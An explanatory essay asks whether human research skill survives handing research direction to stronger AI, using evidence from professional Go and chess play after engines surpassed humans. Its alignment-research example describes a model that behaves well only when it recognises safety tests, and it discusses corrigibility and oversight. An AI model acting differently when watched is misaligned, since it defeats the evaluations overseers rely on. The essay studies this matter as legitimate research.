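# Whether human research capacity survives handing research direction to stronger AI

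## What would it mean for human research capacity to survive?

Human research capacity is the ability of a community of people to choose worthwhile questions, do the work, judge the results and train successors. AI systems now do a growing share of research, most visibly in mathematics and AI development, and their makers intend to increase that share. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If such systems come to choose research questions better than people do, people will have a reason to let them choose. Research may then go faster, but people may also lose the expertise they would need to check the AI's work, correct it or take it over again.

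People worry that humans will lose research capacity if they hand research direction to stronger AI, because skills commonly fade without practice. But human play in Go and chess improved after programs became far stronger than any person. Both can be true because "capacity" covers several abilities, and a community can lose one while keeping the rest.

### Four abilities in one project

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend and to detect when they don't. A team in this field might suspect that a model behaves well in safety tests only because it recognises them as tests. Somebody has to decide whether to investigate this suspicion for four months ahead of a dozen other concerns, and whether to drop it if the first results are unclear. Somebody also has to do the work, which involves writing scenarios that resemble ordinary office tasks, pairing each with a version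 that looks like a test, running both thousands of times and tracking down bugs.

Suppose a model misbehaves equally often in test scenarios and in scenarios meant to seem ordinary. It may be unable to tell them apart in any way that matters, or the "ordinary" scenarios may have looked just as artificial to it as the tests, in which case the experiment has measured nothing. A person has to read the transcripts and judge which explanation is right. A new colleague reads the same transcripts alongside someone who has read thousands, argues about them, and in a few years runs a project alone.

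Research direction is the choice of which questions to pursue, in what order, and when to drop them. Research taste is skill at predicting which questions and approaches will prove worthwhile. A team can have either without the other, as when a team with excellent taste gives away the direction of its work.

### Tacit knowledge, and two ways to lose skill

An experienced reader of transcripts often senses that something is wrong before being able to say what. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of know-how tacit knowledge. His example in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) was that people can recognize a friend's face in a crowd, though hardly anyone can explain how. People acquire tacit knowledge through practice and by working beside someone who already has it.

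Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, apply the idea to laboratory work, where an experienced researcher recognises a result that looks too clean or a curve with the wrong shape. Their running example is the search for solid electrolytes, the materials that carry ions inside a new type of battery. Laboratories in that field know which published recipes tend to leave unwanted by-products, which conductivity readings reflect the shape of the sample rather than the material, and which families of candidates several groups have tried and quietly dropped. Little of this reaches the journals, so AI models that learn from the journals lack it. This is an argument about the limits of AI, but it also implies that if the people who hold such knowledge stop practising, neither the papers nor the models trained on them will preserve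 it.

How much is at risk depends on whether the knowledge is merely unwritten or cannot be written down. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which a machine-learning model trained on unpublished failed syntheses outperformed experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds. Records of failures can apparently replace part of what a laboratory's experienced members know, so an archive can preserve that part. Polanyi's claim was about the knowledge that cannot be written down, which lasts only as long as people use it and pass it on.

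People can lose a skill through lack of practice (deskilling), or newcomers can fail to acquire it because AI does the tasks that used to teach it (never-skilling). Detecting deskilling involves testing the same people without AI, before and after they start relying on it. Detecting never-skilling requires comparing people who trained with AI against people who trained without it, and the damage may stay hidden for years while an older generation keeps up the field's standards.

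Never-skilling is plausible in research because AI is first taking over the kind of work on which people start. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how the company's employees usually advance. At first they carry out tasks that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. Later they receive a goal and design the approach themselves. The most senior decide which problems are worth working on. Anthropic reports that Claude already matches or outperforms skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment but still falls well short in choosing goals.

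OpenAI shows small signs of the same thing. Several of its teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. OpenAI reports that attendance declined in 2026, that one team stopped holding sessions entirely, and that posts to a main technical help channel fell. The company sees this as a sign that a bottleneck is gone, and it probably is. But people also learn things at office hours that aren't in the documentation. Nobody has measured whether OpenAI's researchers know less because of the decline, and the evidence on attendance is anecdotal.

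### A scale of delegation

People can hand research to AI in degrees. The table sets out four arrangements, using the team that suspects its model of recognising tests.

| Arrangement | How it looks for the team |
|---|---|
| AI executes | The team picks the suspicion to study; AI writes the scenarios and runs them. |
| AI proposes, people choose | AI lists ten suspicions with reasons; the team compares them and picks one. |
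| AI chooses, people can veto | AI starts on its own pick unless someone objects by Friday. |
| AI chooses, people learn of it afterwards | The team reads in a monthly report what AI studied and what it dropped. |

People cede research direction when they move from choosing among an AI's proposals to holding a veto, because the AI's choice then goes ahead unless somebody stops it. The formal arrangement can mislead, however. A team that always takes the first item on the AI's list has ceded direction, even if its procedures let it choose. A review board that regularly rejects proposals for its own reasons still has some control, even if it holds only a veto. Useful evidence includes how often people choose something other than the AI's top recommendation and whether they can explain why.

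Carrying out research autonomously is different from choosing its direction. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, selected experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory machinery and revised its estimates based on the results. Adam did nearly everything a scientist does within a project, but its designers had chosen yeast genetics as the field.

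Research direction can also shift without anyone deliberately handing it over. Bisht and colleagues report Hao and others' analysis of 41.3 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but that AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% reduction in the range of topics scientists studied collectively. Bisht and colleagues think researchers drift towards problems with plenty of data and a number to optimise because those suit AI. In these cases people still choose every question, but from a range that AI has narrowed.

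Most research in late 2026 falls under the first two arrangements. People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up or pause a system, according to the company's September report. OpenAI also sorted its coding agents' output by type of work, using a list of research tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. That figure may understate the agents' role in planning because it counts tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces, and a decision to abandon a project can take one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of lines.

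In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), who all have ties to OpenAI, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists who were exploring a field often asked the AI what to investigate. When they came to a specific research question, they typically brought their own and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) go further in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a proposal from Google DeepMind. They sketch markets in which AI agents and human scientists would set priorities together and bargain over laboratories, money and computing power. People in such a market would help choose the research questions but might not have the final say.

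### How much research AI does now

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system needs supervision, and humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, subtitled *The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on 18 November. Udinmwen (2026) gives its headline figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running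 of a finished model.

The evaluation nonprofit METR assessed the overall pace of progress at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the gain. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

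These figures mostly describe doing the work. The results for research taste are mixed and changing quickly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolated one component of taste, the design and interpretation of experiments, by giving AI models and 24 human experts the same eight problems in AI research. The models and experts wrote no code themselves; they all described their experiments to the same coding agent, which ran them and reported back. A model's score was the computing time the best expert needed to reach a given result divided by the time the model needed, so a model that needed 20 hours on a chip where the expert needed 40 would score 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and the leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, leaving computing time aside, has doubled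 only every 14.6 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn fixed the problems in advance and picked ones with quick, checkable feedback. Models do much worse where feedback is slow or vague. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (August 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both attempts. Two papers are a small sample, but METR saw something similar in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

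Even these studies provide little evidence about choosing research questions. The benchmark *Into the Unknown* (2026) likewise takes its research directions from human scientists and tests whether agents can pursue them. The case for handing direction to AI therefore rests on a forecast of what AI will be able to do. Given how quickly TasteVal scores are rising, it would be unwise to assume that this ability is far off.

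### Three tests of survival

In the unaided test, people do the research with the AI switched off. Their performance should be compared with what similar people could do before they had AI. If they had to match the AI instead, every field would fail as soon as the AI became better than people, even if people had lost no ability.

In the judgement test, people receive research done by an AI, some of which has a hidden error or a badly chosen question, and must find and fix the fault. The standard rises as the AI's work becomes harder to follow, so people can start to fail without having lost any skill.

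Under the recovery test, research capacity survives if a community that has lost an ability could rebuild it before needing it. A field that would take five years to retrain its people passes if it can count on ten years' warning, but fails if the need arrives in six months. Whether a community can rebuild in time depends on who is left to teach, what records exist and whether anyone wants to learn.

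A field can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. Mathematicians who could never have found a certain proof can still be sure it is correct if a computer has verified every step, provided the formal statement means what they think it means. They fail the unaided test for that theorem but pass a good part of the judgement test, though the computer's check doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving. Alignment researchers could pass the unaided test and fail the judgement test if they can run the experiments of 2024 by themselves but can't see that an AI's far more elaborate experiment measures the wrong thing. A field of brilliant sixty-year-olds without students passes both tests today but will have nobody to rebuild it in twenty years.

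The judgement test matters most for corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to let people correct, redirect or shut it down. Suppose a perfectly corrigible AI does alignment research. It stops when told to stop and changes whatever people ask it to change, but through an honest mistake it has designed a safety evaluation that misses the failure it should catch. Nobody corrects the AI because nobody notices the mistake. Being allowed to correct a system does little to help people who can't tell when it is wrong. METR's staff could turn down the evaluations that models designed for them, presumably because they design evaluations for a living. People disagree about how much expertise correction takes, since checking work is often easier than doing it. The question has practical importance for OpenAI, which hopes that its automated researcher will do alignment research too and warns that more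 capable systems can become harder to monitor. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that the existing data, mostly benchmarks of what AI can do, may not capture such wider consequences of automation, and proposes metrics to track whether human oversight is keeping up.

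## Did human Go players get better after AI surpassed them?

Professional Go is close to a natural version of the unaided test, because players study at home with engines, programs that play or analyse the game, but compete without them. Archives also hold the moves of major games going back decades. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of lines, and whoever surrounds more territory wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo, an engine from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1, which many had thought was at least a decade away. The following year it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0.

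Professionals couldn't consult AlphaGo, so they could only replay its games and guess at the reasons for its moves. In 2017 they got engines of their own, Leela in February and the open-source Leela Zero in October. For any position, Leela Zero displayed candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning after each, and the predicted line of play. An official of the Korea Baduk Association told Facebook AI (2019) that almost every competitive professional in Korea was using its engine, ELF OpenGo, to analyse games.

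A tool can help people while they use it and still leave them worse off without it. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, give the example of a calculator, which speeds up arithmetic but may weaken the user's own ability to do it. Tournament games show what Go players have retained when they can't use the engine.

### Seventy years of moves

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) scored more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. It used only the first 60 moves of each game because earlier work suggested that players had learned from AI mainly about the early stages of the game. Professional games average over 200 moves, so the study leaves out most of the middle and all of the end.

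The researchers used KataGo, an open-source engine far stronger than any person, as the judge. In each position KataGo chose its own best move, and the researchers compared the chance of winning after that move with the chance of winning after the move the human had played. They ran 10,000 simulations per decision. The result is the Decision Quality Index:

Decision Quality Index = 100% − (win rate after the engine's move − win rate after the human's move)

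Suppose KataGo's move would give Black a 54% chance of winning and the move Black played gives 50%. The difference is 4 percentage points, so Black's move scores 96%. A player who plays the engine's move scores 100%, even in a losing position, because the index measures only the quality of the decision.

The index barely changed from 1950 to 2016, which surprised the researchers, who had expected gradual progress. It rose after AlphaGo's victory and the arrival of public engines. The statistical model accounted for differences between individual players, so stronger players entering the database don't fully explain the rise.

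The average gain was about 0.6 percentage points per move. A separate analysis by Choi and colleagues of 25,033 games played between 2015 and 2019 gives a sense of scale. Before the first public engine, professionals' moves were on average 2.47 percentage points worse than the engine's choice. Afterwards that gap shrank by 0.756 points, or nearly a third. Players also made fewer moves that lost 10 points or more, and their worst mistake of the game became 4 to 7 points smaller. The improvement was greatest early in the game and among younger players.

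### Did new ideas drive the improvement?

Shin and colleagues suspected that engines had encouraged players to abandon tradition. To test this, they found the first move in each game that created a sequence not seen in any earlier game in the database. They subtracted that move's number from 60 to get a Novelty Index, so a game that first departed from earlier games on move 10 scored 50, and a higher score meant an earlier departure. The index had been drifting down for decades, as one would expect when the stock of old games keeps growing, but it jumped after AI surpassed people.

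They then asked whether novel moves were good. The table gives the average quality of each kind of move, in percentage points relative to an ordinary move before AI.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.598 |
| Novel moves | −0.608 | +0.505 |

Before AI, novel moves, meaning those that broke with precedent, were about 0.61 points worse than other moves. Both kinds of move then improved, but novel moves improved by an extra 0.515 points (the interaction term), which left them about 0.09 points worse.

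Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* blurred this distinction. It reported that after AI's wins, novel moves contributed more on average than known moves to better scores. That is right if "contributed" refers to how much each kind of move improved, but a reader could easily conclude that novel moves had become better than known moves, which the regression contradicts.

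The evidence also doesn't fully support the phrase "by increasing novelty" in the paper's title. Each game has only one novel move among the 60 that the researchers examined. Novel moves improved more than ordinary ones, but they directly account for only about 3% of the total gain. A novel move early in the game might have led to better play afterwards, but the regression doesn't test for that. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

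### Did players learn, or only memorise?

Players might have memorised the engines' moves without understanding them. In one of several checks for this, Shin and colleagues removed every human move that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total. If players had improved only by memorising those choices, the other 60% of moves should have been no better than before, but they improved by a similar amount.

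The researchers also split the games into blocks of ten moves. By move 21, 99% of games have reached an unprecedented sequence, so nobody could have memorised the best reply to the whole position. The quality of play still rose in moves 21 to 50. It also rose in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the engine's preferred line, where a memorised sequence should no longer apply.

The researchers ran two further checks on novelty. In the first, they counted only novel moves that differed from the engine's choice, and players still broke with precedent earlier in the game after AI. In the second, they had an engine play itself for 600,000 moves and added these games to the record just before AI's breakthrough, so that a sequence copied from such a game would no longer count as new. The trend hardly changed, and they concluded that memorisation could not be the whole explanation.

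In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, the competitive Go player tuesdaybornwhale finds none of this convincing. Go players memorise *joseki*, standard sequences for one corner of the board, rather than whole-board positions, and early in the game the corners hardly affect each other. In one of tuesdaybornwhale's own practice games, the whole-board position was new by move 7, yet at move 36 both players were still following patterns they knew by heart. The engine also often rates ten or more early moves as nearly equal, so a player can reject its first choice, or face an opponent who does, and still be playing memorised moves.

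This is a serious objection to the tests, and it also applies to the 600,000 added moves, because two games can contain the same four corner patterns in different orders and never match as whole-board sequences. tuesdaybornwhale says that a player makes only five to ten real decisions before move 60, and that these matter less than later ones. On this reading, professionals have copied better openings but are otherwise no stronger, so AI has had a minimal effect on human performance.

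Data on professional openings support the first half of that claim. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021 and recorded the first eight alternating moves in a corner. For 15 years, the four most popular patterns made up 8–13% of play. After public engines arrived, the top four's share rose to 37%. The new most popular pattern, which had almost never occurred before, soon accounted for 18.7%.

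The strongest players converged the most. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns played by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think the best players understand enough to use a new pattern that the engine doesn't explain. The figures would also look the same if the best players had simply spent longer memorising.

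Novelty could rise while variety fell because they measure different things. Players can combine a few fashionable corner patterns into whole-board positions that nobody has seen before. A new pattern also counts as novel the first time someone plays it, but it can be standard a year later.

The second half of the objection, that players are otherwise no stronger, is overstated. Tuesdaybornwhale says the improvement ends at move 60, citing an earlier study, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021). But that study counted each player's moves separately and found improvement in each player's first 50, which is roughly the first 100 moves of the game. Between moves 60 and 100 the local positions start to connect, and tuesdaybornwhale agrees that memory is much less help there, so players who improved in that stretch probably did so partly through understanding.

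The 2021 study found no improvement after about move 100. This is a real limit on what professionals learned, though the study's measure, win rate, may hide some progress. Even early in an even game, a single point can change the win rate substantially. White receives compensation points, called *komi*, for moving second, and tuesdaybornwhale's engine gives White a 44% chance of winning with 6.5 points and 60% with 7.5. If both players now handle the opening better, more games may still be close at move 150, and the same small slip would then reduce the win rate more than it used to. Scoring late moves by points lost would avoid this problem.

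Memorised knowledge also counts in the unaided test. A professional who plays a better opening from memory plays better Go than a predecessor who didn't know it. But memorising the opening doesn't prove that the player could tell when the engine's advice was wrong.

### Was AI the cause?

The 2023 study compares play before and after AI's breakthrough without a control group, so anything else that changed in professional Go around 2017 could have contributed to the improvement. But such a sudden change after six flat decades is unlikely to be a coincidence. The 2021 study comes closer to a controlled comparison.

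Shin, Kim and Kim used South Korea's compulsory military service to compare professional players with and without access to Go engines. Male players must serve for 18 to 24 months, during which most live on a base without a powerful computer and can enter at most about one tournament a month. They tracked 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020 and measured the gap in win rate between each human move and the engine's choice. After October 2017, the gap shrank for players with access to engines but stayed roughly flat for those in the military, with a significant change in only one month.

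Soldiers also lose practice time and contact with other strong players, so the comparison can't completely isolate the engine's effect. Few professionals are serving in the military at any moment, so a modest improvement among them is hard to detect. Still, the comparison is better evidence than the before-and-after trend alone.

Professionals improved only slightly in the 19 months between AlphaGo's victory and the release of Leela Zero, when they could see a superhuman engine's moves but couldn't use one to analyze their own. They improved markedly once they could try out a move and see how the engine rated it and what it would play next. Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people need access to an AI's reasoning to learn from it. But the engine provides only win rates and expected sequences, without explaining why a move is good. Players may have gained mostly from being able to test as many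 moves as they liked.

In all these studies, an engine also judges the moves. If professionals imitate engines, an engine will rate their moves more highly even if they have not become harder to beat. But these engines beat every human, so their ratings are still good evidence of which moves win. The 2021 study used Leela Zero and the 2023 study used KataGo, with similar results. Choi and colleagues also report that the improvement in move quality helped players win games. KataGo has blind spots, some of which its creator describes in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, but they involve rare positions and could hardly produce a trend across millions of moves.

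### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

A match against an engine tests players by results rather than by the engine's evaluation of their moves. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul after losing the first game. The most important condition was that he started every game with a two-stone handicap in his favor, which PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits.

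A two-stone handicap lets Black place two stones before White's first move. The American Go teacher Nate Morse valued it at about 18 points in an August interview with Lantz in *go lives*. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese report on the final game, says the engine estimated Shin Jin-seo's chance of winning at 99% at the start. That estimate assumes a player as strong as the engine. Engines usually make up the deficit against human professionals. Morse estimates that FineArt, another leading engine, wins about 90% of casual games at this handicap.

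The organisers also limited KataGo's computing time. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, Shin Jin-seo had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop computing during his turns. Morse adds that the organisers turned down the settings that make KataGo play more aggressively when it gives a handicap. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes the handicap and the time advantage as an attempt to give the two sides roughly equal chances.

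In the first game KataGo's opening move was so strange that Shin Jin-seo took it for an attempt to exploit him. By Morse's account he played too defensively, then overcompensated by starting a fight in the centre and lost. For the second game he chose the "flying knife", a long and notoriously complicated joseki that fills a whole corner and so leaves the engine less room to catch up. He had learned the correct replies from KataGo. He survived a mid-game fight and won by 4.5 points. 천 (2026) reported in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* that no professional had previously beaten KataGo in an official game, even with two stones.

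Shin Jin-seo won the third game by 11.5 points with hardly any fighting. He started about 18 points ahead, so KataGo gained only around 7 points on him over the entire game. Morse doesn't believe an even game would be close, but points out that the 7-point gain would imply this if taken literally, because White normally gets about 7 points of komi. In this game, Shin was protecting a lead and deliberately gave up points to keep the position simple, and KataGo would have played differently from an even start.

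The result does show that the best living player, given two stones and plenty of time, can beat a restricted version of a leading engine. Many expected less, and people in the Go world had said beforehand that one win would be a success. If Shin Jin-seo had only the 10% chance per game that Morse's figure for FineArt implies, he would have won at least two of three games about 3% of the time. But in the casual games behind that figure, players have only a minute a move and face a different engine with different settings, so the match conditions explain an unknown part of the surprise.

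The match is much weaker evidence about whether people have improved since 2016, because nobody from that time played this engine on these terms. A series of such matches could eventually show a trend. Morse has heard that the sponsors plan to hold one every year and may restore KataGo's thinking time and handicap settings. To make the results comparable, they would need to keep playing some games under the 2026 conditions.

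Morse thinks Shin Jin-seo read out sequences of moves better than KataGo did in all three games, but that KataGo was better at evaluating the resulting positions. A human player can see that two lines would each leave them 7 to 9 points ahead and have no reliable way to tell which is better. If Morse is right, after a decade of study with engines, people are furthest behind them in judging the positions that a line of play leads to.

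### What players say about their own game

Lee Sedol, who retired in 2019 after winning 50 titles, is sure that standards have risen. At a conference in Seoul in September 2026, he said that he and Shin Jin-seo were as far apart in strength as heaven and earth, and that he would now need a handicap to play him. *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (장, 2026) reports that he attributed the gap to the enormous progress of AI. He thinks a player who understands even three out of ten AI moves can reach the top ranks. Lee has not competed for seven years and was comparing himself with an exceptional player, so his remark is weak evidence about professionals in general, but it agrees with the move data, at least for the opening.

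Lee also said that after years of studying AI, players understand it much better and have begun to play human Go again. Morse similarly thinks that top professionals have moved from memorising long sequences to learning principles, and that they no longer apply most of what they learn against AI when they play each other. If they are right, the uniformity that Choi and colleagues measured may have been temporary. Their figures stop in 2021, and repeating their count of corner patterns for later years would show whether it was.

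Engines seem to affect weaker players differently. Morse tests theories with KataGo by predicting how it will rate a move and, when he is wrong, trying to work out why. He sees less experienced players treat the engine as an answer sheet, which makes them overconfident about which move was right and frustrated when they can't find it themselves. Tuesdaybornwhale is tempted to stop thinking whenever the engine is on, and describes an old acquaintance who reached the highest rank on an online server and credited studying with AI, though his games showed that he was letting the engine choose his moves. Tuesdaybornwhale writes that such cheats often believe they are still playing and learning for themselves.

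Tournament professionals can consult an engine for as long as they like before a game, but they must choose every move alone. Having to play unaided may be a large part of why access to a stronger player improved them.

AI may be weakening the profession's ability to train successors. Nordic Go Dojo's *Impact of Go AI on the Professional Go World* quotes a professional as saying that demand for paid lessons and teaching games with professionals "has plummeted". Nordic Go Dojo finds this plausible, especially in Asia, but thinks students are making a mistake, since an engine can point to a better move but can't explain why it is better. But engines have also made serious study possible for people who live far from any professional. Morse says he would once have had to go to Asia to find enough strong players to answer his questions.

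These are individual impressions. The studies of move quality don't count students or new professionals, and a drop in the number of either would be slow to affect their results. Their databases include only professionals, and most of those playing in the years up to 2021 had learned the game before any engine was strong enough to learn from.

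## What does chess add after three decades of stronger engines?

Chess players have lived with stronger engines for much longer than Go players have. In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. Publicly available engines caught up with the best human players between 2002 and 2006, according to *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024). Professionals in their twenties cannot remember a time when the best chess player was human.

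### Why ratings can't show whether players improved

Chess players have Elo ratings, which go up when they win and down when they lose. The system predicts results from the difference between two ratings:

A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Chess ratings measure players relative to one another, so if everyone in the world improved equally overnight, neither results nor ratings would change. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, a player rated 2800 should score about 0.76 per game against someone rated 2600, and so should a player rated 2000 against someone rated 1800. Ratings also drift as people enter and leave the pool of players, which is one reason Regan and Haworth (2011) rated players by the quality of their moves instead. *Move-by-Move Dynamics of the Advantage in Chess Matches Reveals Population-Level Learning* reports that the average rating at the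 Chess Olympiad, the main tournament for national teams, has stayed almost constant since 1970, which is compatible with either a large improvement in play or none.

The usual measure of move quality is average centipawn loss, in hundredths of a pawn. If an engine rates White half a pawn ahead after the best move but only a fifth of a pawn ahead after the move White played, White has lost 30 centipawns. The average counts a loss of 200 centipawns the same in any position, although it is a blunder in a level game and hardly matters to a player who is a queen ahead. *AI-powered mechanisms as judges* (2022) points out that players can also lower their average by dragging out a drawn position with safe moves. Bilalić and colleagues therefore relied mainly on an accuracy score, out of 100%, that gives less weight to errors in games already decided.

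### Four decades of accuracy

Bilalić and colleagues used the engine Stockfish to score over 11.6 million moves from games played between 1985 and 2021 by each year's top 20 players, top 20 under the age of 20 and top 20 over 65. They left out the first ten moves of each game, which players at this level know by heart, so memorised openings are less of a concern here than in the Go studies. Preparation can run deeper than ten moves, however, and *Game Intelligence* (2023) mentions a study that excluded the first 15 for this reason.

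The accuracy of the top 20 players was flat until the mid-1990s, rose until the early 2010s and then levelled off. The gain between 1995 and 2010 was small, around 2%. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run*, found a rise of more than 8% in the share of best moves over the same years, but they studied only world champions and their opponents.

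The improvement in chess is harder to credit to engines than the improvement in Go, where move quality had been flat for six decades. According to Nautilus, Strittmatter and colleagues found that chess performance had risen steadily throughout the twentieth century, so some of the later gain might have come without engines. The internet and large game databases also arrived at about the same time as strong engines. Bilalić and colleagues report a correlation of 0.75 between the strength of the best engine and the accuracy of the top 20 players, but any two things that rose over those decades would be correlated.

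A second generation of engines, based on neural networks, arrived in the late 2010s and made no visible difference to the top players. Engines were already so far ahead that players could learn little more from a slightly stronger one. Stockfish is now rated about 3550, compared with 2851 for Magnus Carlsen, the best human player. If the two scales are comparable, Carlsen's expected score against it is under 0.02 per game. Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's neural-network engine, had made him "a very different player", but his accuracy in 2018 and 2019, though among the best of his career, was slightly below its 2012–13 peak. Players' own accounts of what engines did for them therefore need some caution.

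### When only the West had chess computers

The first commercial chess computer went on sale in Western Europe in 1977. Chess computers were practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until 1989, partly because of a Western trade embargo on electronics. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) uses this gap as a natural experiment. It follows over 20,000 players through more than 500,000 tournament games between 1970 and 2000, and compares how Western and Soviet players' results changed after 1977.

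Access to chess computers raised ratings by about 11 points on average. Against a previously equal opponent, this increases the expected score from 50% to 51.6%. The estimate covers everyone in a region where the machines were on sale, including people who never used one, so the gain for actual users was probably larger. Western players also became more likely to beat Soviet players. Average centipawn loss fell too, but not by a statistically significant amount.

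After 1989 the two groups' ratings converged again. That alone would be weak evidence, because the collapse of the Soviet Union changed much else in its players' lives. The differences between players within each region are more convincing. Only players weaker than the best machine on sale that year gained. Players also gained more in countries with few chess events, where human training partners were scarce. Early computers always opened the same way as White, so people mostly practised against them with the white pieces. People's moves improved more in their games as White, though the difference between White and Black could be chance.

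Players with access to computers entered fewer tournaments. They were also worse at taking advantage of an opponent's blunder, which the researchers defined as a move among the worst tenth by centipawn loss. Gaessler and Piezunka's explanation is that machines don't get tired or distracted, so people who trained against them saw fewer such mistakes. This is the closest evidence from chess that training with machines weakens unaided play. The skill involved is noticing someone else's error, which the judgement test also requires. Overall, though, these players won more games. They also trained by playing against the machines and had to find their own moves, whereas a modern engine will show a player the answer at once.

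### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, so its play may reflect ideas that no person has had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract some of these ideas and teach them to grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess.

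AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into thousands of internal numbers, and its search compares many possible continuations. The researchers took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a line from the same search that it rated lower. They then looked for a set of weights, *v*, that scored the preferred line at least as high at every step *t*:

*v* · *z*(preferred line, step *t*) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected line, step *t*)

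Here *z* stands for the internal numbers at that step. The method favours solutions with mostly zero weights, so that each solution captures a single compact idea. The researchers call the result a concept, though it has no name or description. In one example, most players would press an attack on the enemy king, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board.

To find teachable concepts, the researchers used an early version of AlphaZero as a pupil, chosen because it agreed with the finished engine on fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Of the remaining concepts, they discarded the 27.1% that they could not reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games.

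Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no verbal explanation. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
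| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12. That looks too small. If the concepts are independent, eight rises and two falls that average 0.85 imply a standard error of at least 0.3. With an error that large, the gain would probably still be more than chance, but by a smaller margin.

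A bigger problem is that the experiment had no control group. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, a grandmaster may just start looking for strange moves. The researchers acknowledge this, though they think players at this level already look for such moves. Giving other grandmasters equally strange puzzles from unrelated concepts would help settle the question. Nobody appears to have repeated the study with more players, or checked whether the four grandmasters kept what they learned and used it in tournaments.

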